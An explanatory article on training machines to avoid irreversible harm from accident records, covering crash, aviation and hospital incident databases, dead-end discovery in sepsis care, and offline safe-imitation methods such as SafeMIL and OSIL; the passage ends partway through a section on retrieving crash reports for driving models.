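# Learning to avoid catastrophes from records of human accidents and near-misses

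## Accident records and learning from a fixed log

Police forces, hospitals and airlines keep records of things that went wrong, and safety engineers have long read them to find hazards. A newer use is to train machines on them. A learning program uses records of past crashes, overdoses and narrow escapes to work out which actions to avoid. Machines usually learn that an action is deadly by taking it, but nobody can permit that on a public road or in a hospital ward.

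Suppose a truck stops without warning on a wet two-lane road at dusk. The driver behind it swerves into the oncoming lane and dies in a head-on collision, which a police officer records. In a similar situation, another driver brakes instead and stops half a metre short of the truck. The police never learn of this near-miss, so they don't record it.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a runaway response to infection, and his blood pressure is falling. The doctors can give him more fluid through a drip, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, or both. They choose to give a lot of fluid. His lungs fill and he dies two days later. Every reading and every dose is on file. The same unit has treated hundreds of patients with similar readings, many of whom got the drug earlier in their treatment, and some of them died too.

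In both cases, the harm has already happened. Whether a machine can learn to avoid it from the paperwork and monitor traces, without repeating it, depends largely on what the records contain.

### Four kinds of record

A police crash report describes the events, vehicles and people in a collision. Ideally it then goes into a central state database, where staff check it and correct it if necessary. American states differ in their definitions, the fields they use and the threshold above which they collect data. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, developed the voluntary *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria* in 1998 to get states to agree on a minimum set of fields, and last updated it in 2024. The agency also collects written accounts of crashes, which *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma et al., 2025) describes as third-person and templated, with cars labelled "V1" and "V2" and compass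 directions in place of left and right. In this style, the death on the wet road would be something like "V1, eastbound, crossed the centre line and struck V2."

American aviation has had a different channel since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the Federal Aviation Administration funds and NASA runs. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and ground staff can voluntarily and confidentially report any incident they believe compromised safety. People who file within ten days get limited immunity from enforcement. Each entry contains the reporter's account, without identifying details, and codes that analysts add. NASA's *ASRS Coding Taxonomy* lists these codes over fifteen pages. They cover the month and the six-hour block of the day, altitude, weather, light, phase of flight and the crew member's flying hours (in total, in the last 90 days, and on that type of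 aircraft). They also cover what went wrong, who or what detected it, how far apart two aircraft passed, and how the crew responded, such as by taking evasive action or abandoning a landing.

These entries give a lot of detail about incidents in which perhaps nobody got hurt, but NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Some of the numbers are recalled from a frightening moment and may be wrong. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements.

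Hospital staff in England report to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which receives about 3 million records a year, most of them voluntary, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines an incident as anything unexpected or unintended, including a failure to act, that harmed a patient or could have. This includes near-misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. NHS England (2026) has published the full set of questions as a flow chart. Reporters describe what happened in free text, then give the time, place, specialty and things involved (medicines, devices, blood, software and so on). They also record how people's actions differed from what they intended, what anyone did immediately to limit the damage, and how badly the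 patient was harmed, physically and psychologically.

A continuous log keeps recording whether or not anything goes wrong. For each scene, the driving dataset nuScenes, which Patrikar and colleagues use, contains the car's position and orientation, high-resolution camera footage, labelled tracks of the other road users and a detailed map. Intensive-care records similarly contain heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses at successive times, and whether the patient left alive.

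For a learner, the main difference is between continuous logs and event records. Police, aviation and hospital reports are event records, which exist because something went wrong or nearly did. The English service also lets staff submit examples of good care, but these are cases somebody found worth praising rather than routine ones. Only continuous logs include periods when nothing notable happened.

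Continuous driving logs have the opposite gap. Patrikar and colleagues point out that nuScenes and its main counterparts, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contain only safe driving. So the police files include the woman who swerved but have no sensor data, while a fleet log may have plenty of sensor data on the man who braked. Intensive care records are easier for researchers to use because the patients are so ill that the same log contains both deaths and recoveries, along with the readings and treatments that came before them.

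### Three ways to learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step the learner faces a state, the measured part of the situation, such as speed and distance to a truck, or blood pressure and the fluid given so far. The learner takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either directly or by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a fixed number of steps.

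Reward comes late, however. Swerving feels fine for half a second. The learner therefore needs a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here s is the starting state, the r's are the rewards at each of the H remaining steps, and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the learner takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. On the wet road, the useful lesson comes from comparing Q(truck stopped ahead, swerve) with Q(truck stopped ahead, brake).

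The people in the log followed an unwritten policy, which researchers call the behaviour policy. It describes how often they took each action in a given situation, such as how often drivers braked or swerved when a truck was stopped a certain distance ahead.

Imitation learning copies the behaviour policy without using rewards. The program learns to predict what the human did in each state, and then does the same. Patrikar and colleagues report that driving systems that go straight from sensors to decisions learn mainly in this way, from incident-free driving by experts. Such data show good driving but contain no direct instruction about what to avoid. Adding crash records to the training data would not help, because a pure imitator would also copy the driving that led to the crashes.

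In online reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the reward, adjusts and acts again. This requires exploration, which means trying actions to find out what they do. In its plain form, the method would at some point have a car swerve in front of oncoming traffic, because it had no other way of scoring that action.

Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards without exploration. The learner gets a fixed log in which each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If a death carries a large negative reward, the learner lowers its estimate of the value of the action just before it, then of the actions that led to that situation, and so on backwards. In principle, it can outperform the people it learns from. For example, if one doctor managed the early hours of sepsis well and another managed the later hours well, the learner could combine the two approaches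 even if no patient had ever received both.

An offline learner cannot test the policy it learns from the log. If it overrates an action, the mistake remains until somebody uses the policy, whereas an online learner would try the action and discover the mistake. The scope for such mistakes depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the situations the new policy would meet and the actions it would take. Steier says that where coverage fails completely, a learner cannot reliably improve on anything without further assumptions. He also argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on current practice.

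### What one entry leaves out

Event records are poorly suited to offline learning. Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward sets a pump to deliver ten times the intended dose of morphine. The patient stops breathing, a colleague notices, and the team revives him. Even if the nurse fills in the English form conscientiously, an offline learner would still have difficulty using the report.

An algorithm learning from these records would need the patient's state before the event, including breathing rate, kidney function and other drugs taken in the previous few hours. The form has fields for age, sex and ethnicity but none for these details, though they may appear in the free text.

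The flow chart covers the action better. The nurse can record that the patient received too much medication, how that happened, and which device was involved. But there is no separate question for the number of milligrams, so the nurse can again enter it only in the free text.

Staff describe how events departed from what they intended, so their reports usually imply one alternative, the correct dose. That is more than most crash reports offer. But nobody knows how this patient would have fared on half the dose, or on another painkiller, because nobody tried it. A continuous log also lacks this information for any one patient, but it includes other patients, some of whom did get the other treatment.

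The last missing item is how often the same action ended well, and here careful form-filling cannot help at all. Go back to the road, with invented figures. Among 1,000 police reports of crashes behind a stopped vehicle, 900 drivers had braked and 100 had swerved. Braking looks nine times as dangerous. Now suppose that sensor logs from the same roads show drivers in that position braking 90,000 times and swerving 2,000 times. Braking then ended in a crash 1% of the time, and swerving 5%. The police files yield the share of crashes that involved a swerve, whereas the learner needs the share of swerves that ended in a crash. Bayes' rule connects the two:

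P(crash | swerve) = P(swerve | crash) × P(crash) / P(swerve)

Both P(crash) and P(swerve) come from ordinary driving, which event records leave out. (Even the 5% does not prove that the swerve was the worse choice. Perhaps drivers swerve only when it is already too late to brake.)

The organisations that keep these databases acknowledge this limitation. AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*, from the US federal agency for healthcare research, counts 3,766,017 hospital events between 2010 and 2025, and AHRQ states that nobody can use them to calculate how common any such event is. More entries of the same kind would not change that. The FAA, noting that many incidents also go unreported, advises against using its aviation reports for distributions or trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents. This advice seems right, because one honest report is enough to establish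 that a pump can deliver ten times the intended dose, but establishing how often that happens, or whether a different way of setting the pump would be safer, requires a record of ordinary shifts.

Patrikar and colleagues similarly conclude that crash reports contain valuable information about causes, but that engineers cannot use them directly to train a driving policy.

### Harm that cannot be undone

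For research on this problem, "catastrophe" should mean a harm that cannot be undone, such as a death. A wrecked car is expensive but is not a catastrophe in this sense, because its owner can buy another and drive more carefully. If driving software kills someone, its next version may brake, but that does not help the person who died.

Hospital records classify harm differently. NHS England's "severe" grade for physical harm covers permanent harm, but also more than two extra weeks in hospital and any case that needed immediate life-saving treatment. The morphine patient belongs in this grade even if he recovers fully. Deaths have their own grade, which staff select when the incident may have contributed, so a fatal grade does not establish that the error killed the patient. The grades reflect only actual harm, so the same error would count as no harm if the colleague had spotted the pump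 setting before any drug reached the patient. Anyone who wants to train a machine on these records has to separate out the irreversible cases first.

The standard measures of success in reinforcement learning do not single out catastrophes. The most common measure is regret, the total reward a learner forgoes through poor choices while it is still learning. Steier calls this an average-case measure, suited to settings that tolerate occasional mistakes and leave plenty of time afterwards. He observes that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges.

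An average score can hide rare deaths, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each completed trip scores 1 and each death subtracts 1,000. Policy A drives briskly and kills someone once in 100,000 trips, so its average is 0.99. Policy B never kills anyone, but it is slow, and the delay reduces the value of every trip by 2%, so its average is 0.98. Policy A scores higher, even though it kills about ten people over a million trips.

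Raising the penalty for a death from 1,000 to anything above 2,000 would put B ahead, but the ranking would then depend on a number that somebody had to choose. The log may also contain no deaths. In a record of 50,000 trips under policy A, the chance of this is about 61%, and A then scores a perfect 1 whatever the penalty.

Steier's preferred kind of guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value lies within ε of the best possible. This is useful protection against an unlucky sample of data, but it does not close the gap by itself, because the value is still an expected total. If ε is 0.02, a death counts as a loss of 1,000, and A and B are the only policies available, both satisfy the guarantee.

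Small risks also add up with repetition. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash sounds negligible for one trip, but over 10,000 trips the chance of at least one fatal crash is about 63%. A better measure than the risk per trip is the probability that a policy reaches a catastrophe at any point during its use. Designers can cap that probability and compare ordinary performance only among the policies that stay under the cap. The cap can't sensibly be zero, because a competent driver has to move and, as Patrikar and colleagues remark, the safest policy for a car is to remain stopped.

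## Learning which actions lead to irreversible harm

To keep a policy under a cap on catastrophes, a learner only has to know which actions lead to them, which is easier than knowing which action is best. Suppose a log contains ten sepsis patients with similar readings who got the largest dose of fluid, and all ten died. If nothing else explains the deaths, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the dose kills more than 74% of such patients. Finding the better of two reasonable treatments, with death rates of 10% and 12%, takes far more data. A trial would need about 3,800 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

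Most of this gap comes from the size of the effect. A slightly harmful treatment is as hard to detect as a slightly helpful one. But anyone trying to prevent irreversible harm cares most about plainly deadly actions, which can be identified from a few cases.

Identifying fatal treatments also takes less data than finding the best ones because treatment is a sequence of decisions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) divided sepsis care into four-hour steps with 25 possible treatments at each. One day of care then allows 25⁶, or about 244 million, different sequences, but the data covered 19,611 patients. To find the best treatment at one step, a learner has to know how each option turns out when the best later treatments follow it, and perhaps no patient ever got that combination. If an option makes death certain,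 the learner can ignore later treatments because none of them can prevent it.

Fatemi and colleagues therefore call avoidance an exponentially smaller problem than finding the best policy. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* goes further and says the usual goal, the best possible outcome for the patient, is infeasible with the data hospitals have.

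### Dead-end discovery, step by step

A dead-end is a state in which a bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does. A driver may reach one a fraction of a second before a collision, when neither braking nor steering can prevent it. A patient may reach one a day or more before dying. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compared this to a dead-end road, where every foot past the last turning is already part of the dead end. A method that looked only at the last action before a death would often blame the wrong one, because the decision that mattered came earlier.

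Dead-end discovery, the method of Fatemi and colleagues, starts by assigning a reward of −1 to any step that ends in death and 0 to every other step, including the step on which a patient recovers. It doesn't discount delayed rewards, so a certain death counts as −1 however many steps away it is. Many other reinforcement learning methods shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a certain death ten steps away would count as only about −0.35.

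The value of an action under these rewards, Q_D, then obeys a simple equation:

Q_D(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + max Q_D(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The reward r is −1 if s′ is death and 0 otherwise, and the last term is the value of the best action available in s′ (zero once the patient has died or recovered). Because the only nonzero reward is −1 for death, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death achievable with any later treatment after taking action a in state s.

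This design avoids having to decide how much a death should count against other outcomes, because no other outcome earns a reward.

Suppose a treatment kills the patient at once with probability 0.3. With probability 0.5 it leads to a second state, in which even the best available treatment kills with probability 0.4. Otherwise it cures him. The best value in the second state is −0.4, so

Q_D = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.5

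and the risk of death is at least 0.5. Fatemi and colleagues turn this number into a cap on how often a policy π may choose the action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The policy may therefore choose this treatment at most half the time. If the second state were a dead-end, the risk would be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the cap would fall to 0.2.

The cap guarantees what the paper calls treatment security. If an action leads to immediate death or a dead-end with a combined probability of at least λ, a secure policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. In the first version of the example, that combined probability is 0.3, so security alone would allow the treatment up to 70% of the time. The cap is stricter because it also includes the 0.2 chance of dying later despite the best care.

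Even so, the cap is a weak rule for choosing treatments. It permits a doctor to choose a treatment with a 50% death rate half the time when another has a 5% death rate, which no sensible doctor would do. In a dead-end, every action has a cap of zero, including doing nothing. The doctor must choose one, so no policy can obey the caps. The cap is more useful as a warning, which is how Fatemi and colleagues used it on patient data.

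The method also tolerates overestimates of risk. The learner may not know the best treatment in the second state, but it can observe what happened to the patients who reached it. If 60% of them died under their actual doctors' care, using 0.6 in place of 0.4 gives a risk of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and a cap of 0.4. That is more cautious than necessary, but still secure. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the estimates are too pessimistic, and the true value of any policy, including the behaviour policy, can serve as the estimate. This is probably the best argument for learning from recorded failures, since a learner can rule out an action without working out ideal care.

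The guarantee fails when values are overestimated. Neural networks trained in this way tend to overestimate values, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to missed dangers. The argument for the "exponentially smaller" claim applies only to a table that has a separate entry for each pair of state and treatment and starts every entry at −1. With that starting value, any treatment that nobody recorded is rated as certain to cause death. The researchers had to use neural networks instead of a table for patient data, so neither result carries over automatically.

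To guard against errors, they train a second network with the opposite rewards: +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. Its value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. In the example this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is one minus the risk of death. The second network would add nothing if the estimates were perfect, but the two networks learn from different signals and make partly different mistakes, so the method confirms a danger only when both networks detect it.

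The team first tried the method on Life-Gate, a small grid in which a player has to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". In one zone the player's actions have no effect, and at each step it drifts towards a death gate with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put. The player is given only its coordinates, not where the zone begins. After training, Q_D was close to −1 across most of the zone, and a threshold of −0.7 separated the zone from nearly everything else. But a simulated player can die as often as the training requires, so Life-Gate tests the mathematics but not whether the method can learn from scarce records.

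### The sepsis study of 2021

The test on real patient data used MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. Of the 19,611 sepsis patients, 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. The records were divided into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and lactate. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressors, the drugs that narrow blood vessels. One network compressed each patient's history into a state of 64 numbers, and the death and recovery networks then scored all 25 treatments in that state.

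The team trained the networks on three-quarters of the patients and reported results for a held-out fifth, 2,660 who survived and 282 who died. Because few steps end in death, they added two fatal final steps to every 62 steps drawn from the main data. This helps a network learn from rare deaths but also makes death look more common than it was, so the outputs are better read as risk scores than as probabilities.

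A treatment got a red flag if Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R was at or below 0.75. Taken literally, the first threshold means a risk of death of at least 25%. A looser yellow flag used −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, the team applied the same thresholds to the median score of the 25 treatments rather than the highest, because the highest of 25 unreliable estimates is quite likely to be wrong. About half the treatments therefore look risky in a red state, whereas all of them lead to death in a true dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a dead-end in the mathematical sense.

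The table gives the share of red flags at different times before the end of the record, which is death for one group and discharge for the other.

| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
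| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The method flagged just over 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. If 96 of every 1,000 patients die, as in the whole cohort, it would produce about 12 correct flags and 5 false ones. Roughly two out of three flagged patients would die, which is a good rate for a hospital alarm. But the other 84 patients who die would have no red flag at that point, so the absence of a flag is not reassuring.

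On its own, the death network flagged 16.3% of the treatments given to dying patients at 24 hours and 1.1% of those given to survivors. The second network was worth adding because requiring both to agree removed nearly half of the false flags but only about a quarter of the correct ones.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these error rates. The team set the thresholds after looking at histograms of scores, and the histograms in the paper come from the test patients. Thresholds chosen that way usually perform better on those patients than on new ones. Counting flagged survivors as false positives is also debatable, because some may have received a dangerous treatment and been lucky.

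Persistent flags were more informative than brief ones. Only 0.5% of survivors had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with roughly a third of those who died. Most of those who died did not arrive in a hopeless condition, at least by this measure, since 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours.

Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors with long enough records around the time of their first flag, red or yellow. Before the flag, the two groups had similar scores from the networks and for organ failure. Afterwards they diverged. The networks' scores had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and the treatments given scored well below the fifth-best of the 25 options. They conclude that better treatments were available. They may be right, but doctors also step up treatment when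 a patient is getting worse, so the flags alone do not establish that the treatments caused the deaths.

The researchers listed several other limits. Their networks probably still extrapolated to treatments that the log hardly contained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a value estimate for an action absent from the data has no recorded outcome behind it. The researchers had not tested the method at another hospital, asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments, or checked whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. They intended it to help doctors narrow their options, and said that nobody should use it alone to withhold care.

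### A more cautious version

Two years later, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argued in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the original method was too optimistic because it reduced each treatment to a single expected value. Their networks estimate the distribution of each treatment's outcomes, and the alarm depends on the average of the worst ones, known as the conditional value at risk. A setting, α, determines how much of the distribution counts as the worst.

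With α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of outcomes counts. If a treatment kills 5% of patients, half of that worst tenth die, so the score is −0.5 and the cap falls from 0.95 to 0.5. If it kills 10% or more, that whole tenth die, the score is −1, and the policy may never choose it. At α = 1, the method uses the ordinary average. A hospital can use α to set how cautious the alarm is.

Killian and colleagues also added a training penalty that keeps the networks from giving high values to treatments that rarely appear in the records. They tested the new version on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the earlier database. On average, the new version raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier than the old one.

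The flags also came earlier for survivors, by a similar margin, so some of the lead reflects a more sensitive alarm. A fairer comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, which combines detections and false alarms over all thresholds. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1. The original method scored 0.663 on these patients. Adding the penalty alone raised that to 0.769, modelling the distribution alone raised it to 0.774, and doing both raised it to 0.791. The paper's headline figure of 20% better detection is roughly the relative increase from 0.663 to 0.791.

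The focus on worst cases probably did not produce this gain. A patient either dies or survives, so with perfect estimates the worst-case score depends only on the probability of death, p. The score equals −p/α until it reaches −1, where it stays. Ranking patients by that score therefore cannot separate them better than ranking them by p. The improvement more likely came from how the team trained the networks, and the penalty alone accounts for most of it.

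Both studies used old records, and no doctor acted on a flag in either. In 2021, MIT News reported that the researchers hoped to try the method on data from other hospitals. By 2023, Killian and colleagues were working with clinicians to apply the new version, but they said that nobody had validated it thoroughly enough for immediate use. They also made no causal claims about individual treatments.

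Related ideas have since appeared elsewhere in medicine. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Kim and colleagues for managing drugs that can damage the kidneys. The method learns offline and treats eight adverse outcomes as end points, including acute kidney injury and septic shock. A second method, by Yan and colleagues, restricts both individual treatments and the course of the patient's condition to keep recommendations within the range of clinical experience.

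### Putting a cap into the learning problem

Dead-end discovery identifies dangers but leaves out everything else that an action is for. A car also has to get somewhere. The standard way to combine the two aims is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps rewards and harms in separate accounts:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here r is the reward at step t, c is the cost (a number for the harm done at that step), b is the highest total cost the designer will accept, and γ is the discount factor. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

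In the earlier hypothetical example, driving policy A was faster but killed someone once in 100,000 trips, while policy B killed nobody. If the cost is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected cost per trip is the probability of a death. A limit of one in a million rules out policy A, however much time it saves, so policy B is chosen with its average score of 0.98. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but a death rate is easier to discuss in public than a penalty in units of reward.

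The limit applies to the average cost, which matters when costs can take other values. If b is 10, a policy may have a cost of zero on nine trips and 100 on the tenth. Discounting can also understate late harm, since a factor of 0.99 reduces a cost 100 steps away to about 37%.

The practical obstacle is obtaining c, because someone has to judge how harmful each action was in each state, and records rarely contain this. A hospital log at least gives the time of death. A fleet operator may know only that a drive ended in a crash or that a passenger complained, without knowing which of the drive's several thousand steps was at fault.

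### Spreading the blame over the steps

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, tried to learn the cost from two sets of trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The smaller set contains only trajectories that somebody has marked as unwanted. The larger set is unlabelled and mixes good runs with bad ones. Neither set contains rewards or costs.

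A network assigns every step a cost between 0 and 1, and the cost of a trajectory is the discounted sum over its steps. The network never gets the right answer for a single step. Training only pushes it to give unwanted trajectories a higher total, C, than unlabelled ones, through a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(unwanted ranks higher) = exp(C_unwanted) / [exp(C_unwanted) + exp(C_unlabelled)]

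For example, two drives might have ten steps each, with three steps of tailgating in the unwanted drive and none in the other. At first the network gives every step a cost of 0.5, so both drives total 5, ignoring the discount, and the formula gives 50%. If the network raises the cost of tailgating to 0.9 and lowers the cost of every other step to 0.1, the totals become 3.4 and 1.0, and the formula gives 92%. If each drive also includes one step of pulling out of a parking space, raising the cost of that step adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't change the formula's result. Training therefore raises the cost of steps that are common in unwanted runs and rare in the others. It will also give rain a high cost if most of the unwanted drives, but few of the others, took place in the rain.

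The unlabelled trajectories supply the ordinary driving that crash files lack. The 17,730 survivors played the same part in the sepsis study.

Unlabelled runs can be bad too, so a single comparison may be between two bad runs. SafeMIL therefore compares groups, or "bags", of runs by their average cost. If only 10% of the unlabelled runs are good, a random bag of 64 still has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one good run. The paper proves that the bag of runs labelled as bad then has the higher average cost, but the proof assumes that all bad runs have about the same cost. Without that assumption, one good run among 64 might not lower the average enough. In the experiments, each bag held 128 pieces of runs, each five or ten steps long. Many pieces of a bad run are harmless, so the method relies on the average to show the difference between bags.

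In the last stage, the program imitates the unlabelled runs, weighting each one by exp(−C/β), where C is the run's total cost and β was 0.5 in the experiments. A run with a total cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a total cost of 3, so the worst runs have little influence on the policy.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three, a walker, swimmer or four-legged "ant" has to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot has to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each task had 50 unwanted and 200 unlabelled trajectories. The team also trained a reference policy with access to the true rewards and costs. The table shows how much more cost each method incurred than the reference, so lower is better and a negative number means less cost than the reference.

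| Task | Plain imitation | Best of three earlier methods | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL did best on four tasks and worse than an earlier method on two. On the circling task, its excess cost was about eight times that of the best competing method. On the button task, its mean cost was below the reference overall but 97 above it in the worst fifth of runs.

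The selection of the data also made the problem easier. The team built the unlabelled set from the quarter of runs with the lowest cost and the quarter with the highest, and left out the runs in between, although such cases are common in real driving.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) puts those cases back. It learns the cost from similar comparisons, with an extra training term that pushes the network to represent neighbouring steps of a trajectory similarly. Unlike SafeMIL, it also learns a long-run cost, Q_c(s, a), which covers an action and everything that follows it. Q_c plays a similar role to −Q_D in dead-end discovery, because it traces the cost of a harmful step back to the choices that led there. Besides deciding which recorded runs to copy, which is all SafeMIL can do, OSIL can shift the policy towards a different action when the recorded one leads to harm later.

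With no rewards in the data, OSIL needs some other way to keep the policy useful. Burnwal and colleagues assume that the people or programs behind the log were good at the task, whatever their safety, and they prove that a policy that stays close to the log cannot lose too much reward. The bound is loose. With the discount of 0.99 that they use, the permitted loss contains a factor of 200. In practice, the program minimises a sum of two terms:

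−E[log π(a | s)] + α × E[Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))]

The first term is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. The second is the long-run cost from the starting state s₀, multiplied by a penalty weight α (unrelated to the α in the worst-case method). The program raises α when it estimates that the policy's choices have a higher cost than the recorded ones, and lowers α when it estimates that their cost is lower.

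The limit b no longer appears in this formula, and it isn't in SafeMIL's weighting either. Both papers start from a constrained problem but replace the constraint with a trade-off that the designer tunes, so neither method can guarantee staying under a limit set in advance.

OSIL was tested on the same six tasks. By the paper's own measure, its safety was on average nearly 2.8 times better than the best rival's. SafeMIL's equivalent figure was a median of 3.7, but the two papers use different reference policies and scales, so the higher figure is not evidence that SafeMIL, the older method, is better. OSIL's learned costs tracked the true total costs well on the walker, ant and circling tasks, but only partly on the other three.

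The experiments with worse data are more relevant to accident records. On the circling task, the policies became less safe at each step as the number of unwanted examples fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, though OSIL still did better than the other methods. It also did better when 20% of the runs labelled "unwanted" were really random picks from the main data, but its performance declined as that share rose towards 50%.

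None of the tasks contains a catastrophe. A robot that breaks the speed limit carries on and can break it again at the next step, so costs add up over a run. In the SafeMIL data, unwanted runs on the walker task had an average cost of over 300. The results show that a program can use labels on whole runs to work out which steps people object to, but not that it can do so when the harmful step happens once and ends the run.

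Burnwal and colleagues add that their method needs examples covering the whole range of bad behaviour, and that it may fail to avoid anything missing from them. When they mixed dangerous runs with merely useless ones, such as a robot standing still or wandering in circles, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks they tried. There are so many ways to be useless that a small set of examples could not cover them, and the mixed set had too few dangerous runs to learn from. Police files are closer to this mixed set than to one containing only dangerous runs, since they include drivers who stalled on a level crossing as well as drivers who raced through red lights.

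## Learning from written crash reports and crash video

Dead-end discovery and SafeMIL both learn from sequences of recorded states and actions, which a police report doesn't contain. The officer arrives after the crash, interviews the people who are able to talk, inspects the damage and writes a few paragraphs that call the vehicles "V1" and "V2". Much of what people know about road accidents exists only in such reports, so a learner has to work out the situation and the driver's choice from prose.

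### What a written account leaves out

Written crash reports often omit speeds and timings. *TRACER* (2026), which describes software for reconstructing crashes from reports, notes that the evidence often fits several accounts of how the vehicles moved. "V1 crossed the centre line and struck V2" could describe a driver who swerved at the last moment, or one who drifted across over three seconds while looking at a phone, and these mistakes have different remedies. The software narrows the options by looking up similar crashes, so its reconstruction is partly a guess based on how those crashes happened.

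Road conditions are also hard to recover from police narratives. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six language models the police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas and asked them to fill in six fields of the official record. Across 4,194 crashes, the models agreed with the official database least often on lighting, road surface and the presence of roadworks. GPT-5.5 High did best of the six, but a rule that always gave the most common answer agreed with the database more often. Such a rule is useless in practice, because if most roads are dry it never identifies a wet one. Agreement varied more between fields than between models, which suggests that a better model alone would not close the gap. Bharati and colleagues caution that a mismatch may come from the model, the database, the matching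 of the two files or a narrative with too little detail.

The person writing the report also knows how the incident ended. *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014) points out that people who report to the ASRS include what they think caused the incident. That is useful to an investigator, but it can mislead a learner about what was visible at the time. The officer reporting the wet-road crash mentions the oncoming car because the driver died hitting it, but the driver may never have seen it.

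*Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses crash narratives to recommend changes to road junctions, and says that researchers have mostly used them to describe hazards or extract facts. An engineer redesigning a junction can read many reports and take months to decide, so a gap in any one report matters less than it would for a driver who has about a second to react to a stopped truck.

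### Looking up precedents

Patrikar and colleagues use crash reports without training on them. To judge an action, their system looks up similar past cases and passes them to GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that accepts text and images.

A language model first rewrites each report from the driver's point of view. It replaces "V2" with something like "the car in front", changes compass directions to relative ones, and removes irrelevant technical detail. The model then turns the account into a scene-action graph, a set of labelled descriptions of the road, the driver's own vehicle and its action, the obstacles and their actions, and whether there was a collision. For the death on the wet road, the road entry might be "two lanes, wet, dusk" and the action entry "swerves into the oncoming lane".

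Ordinary drives from nuScenes go through a similar process, except that another model first writes captions for the video. Both kinds of record end up in the same format and go into one index, which includes about 1,400 crash reports as negative examples.

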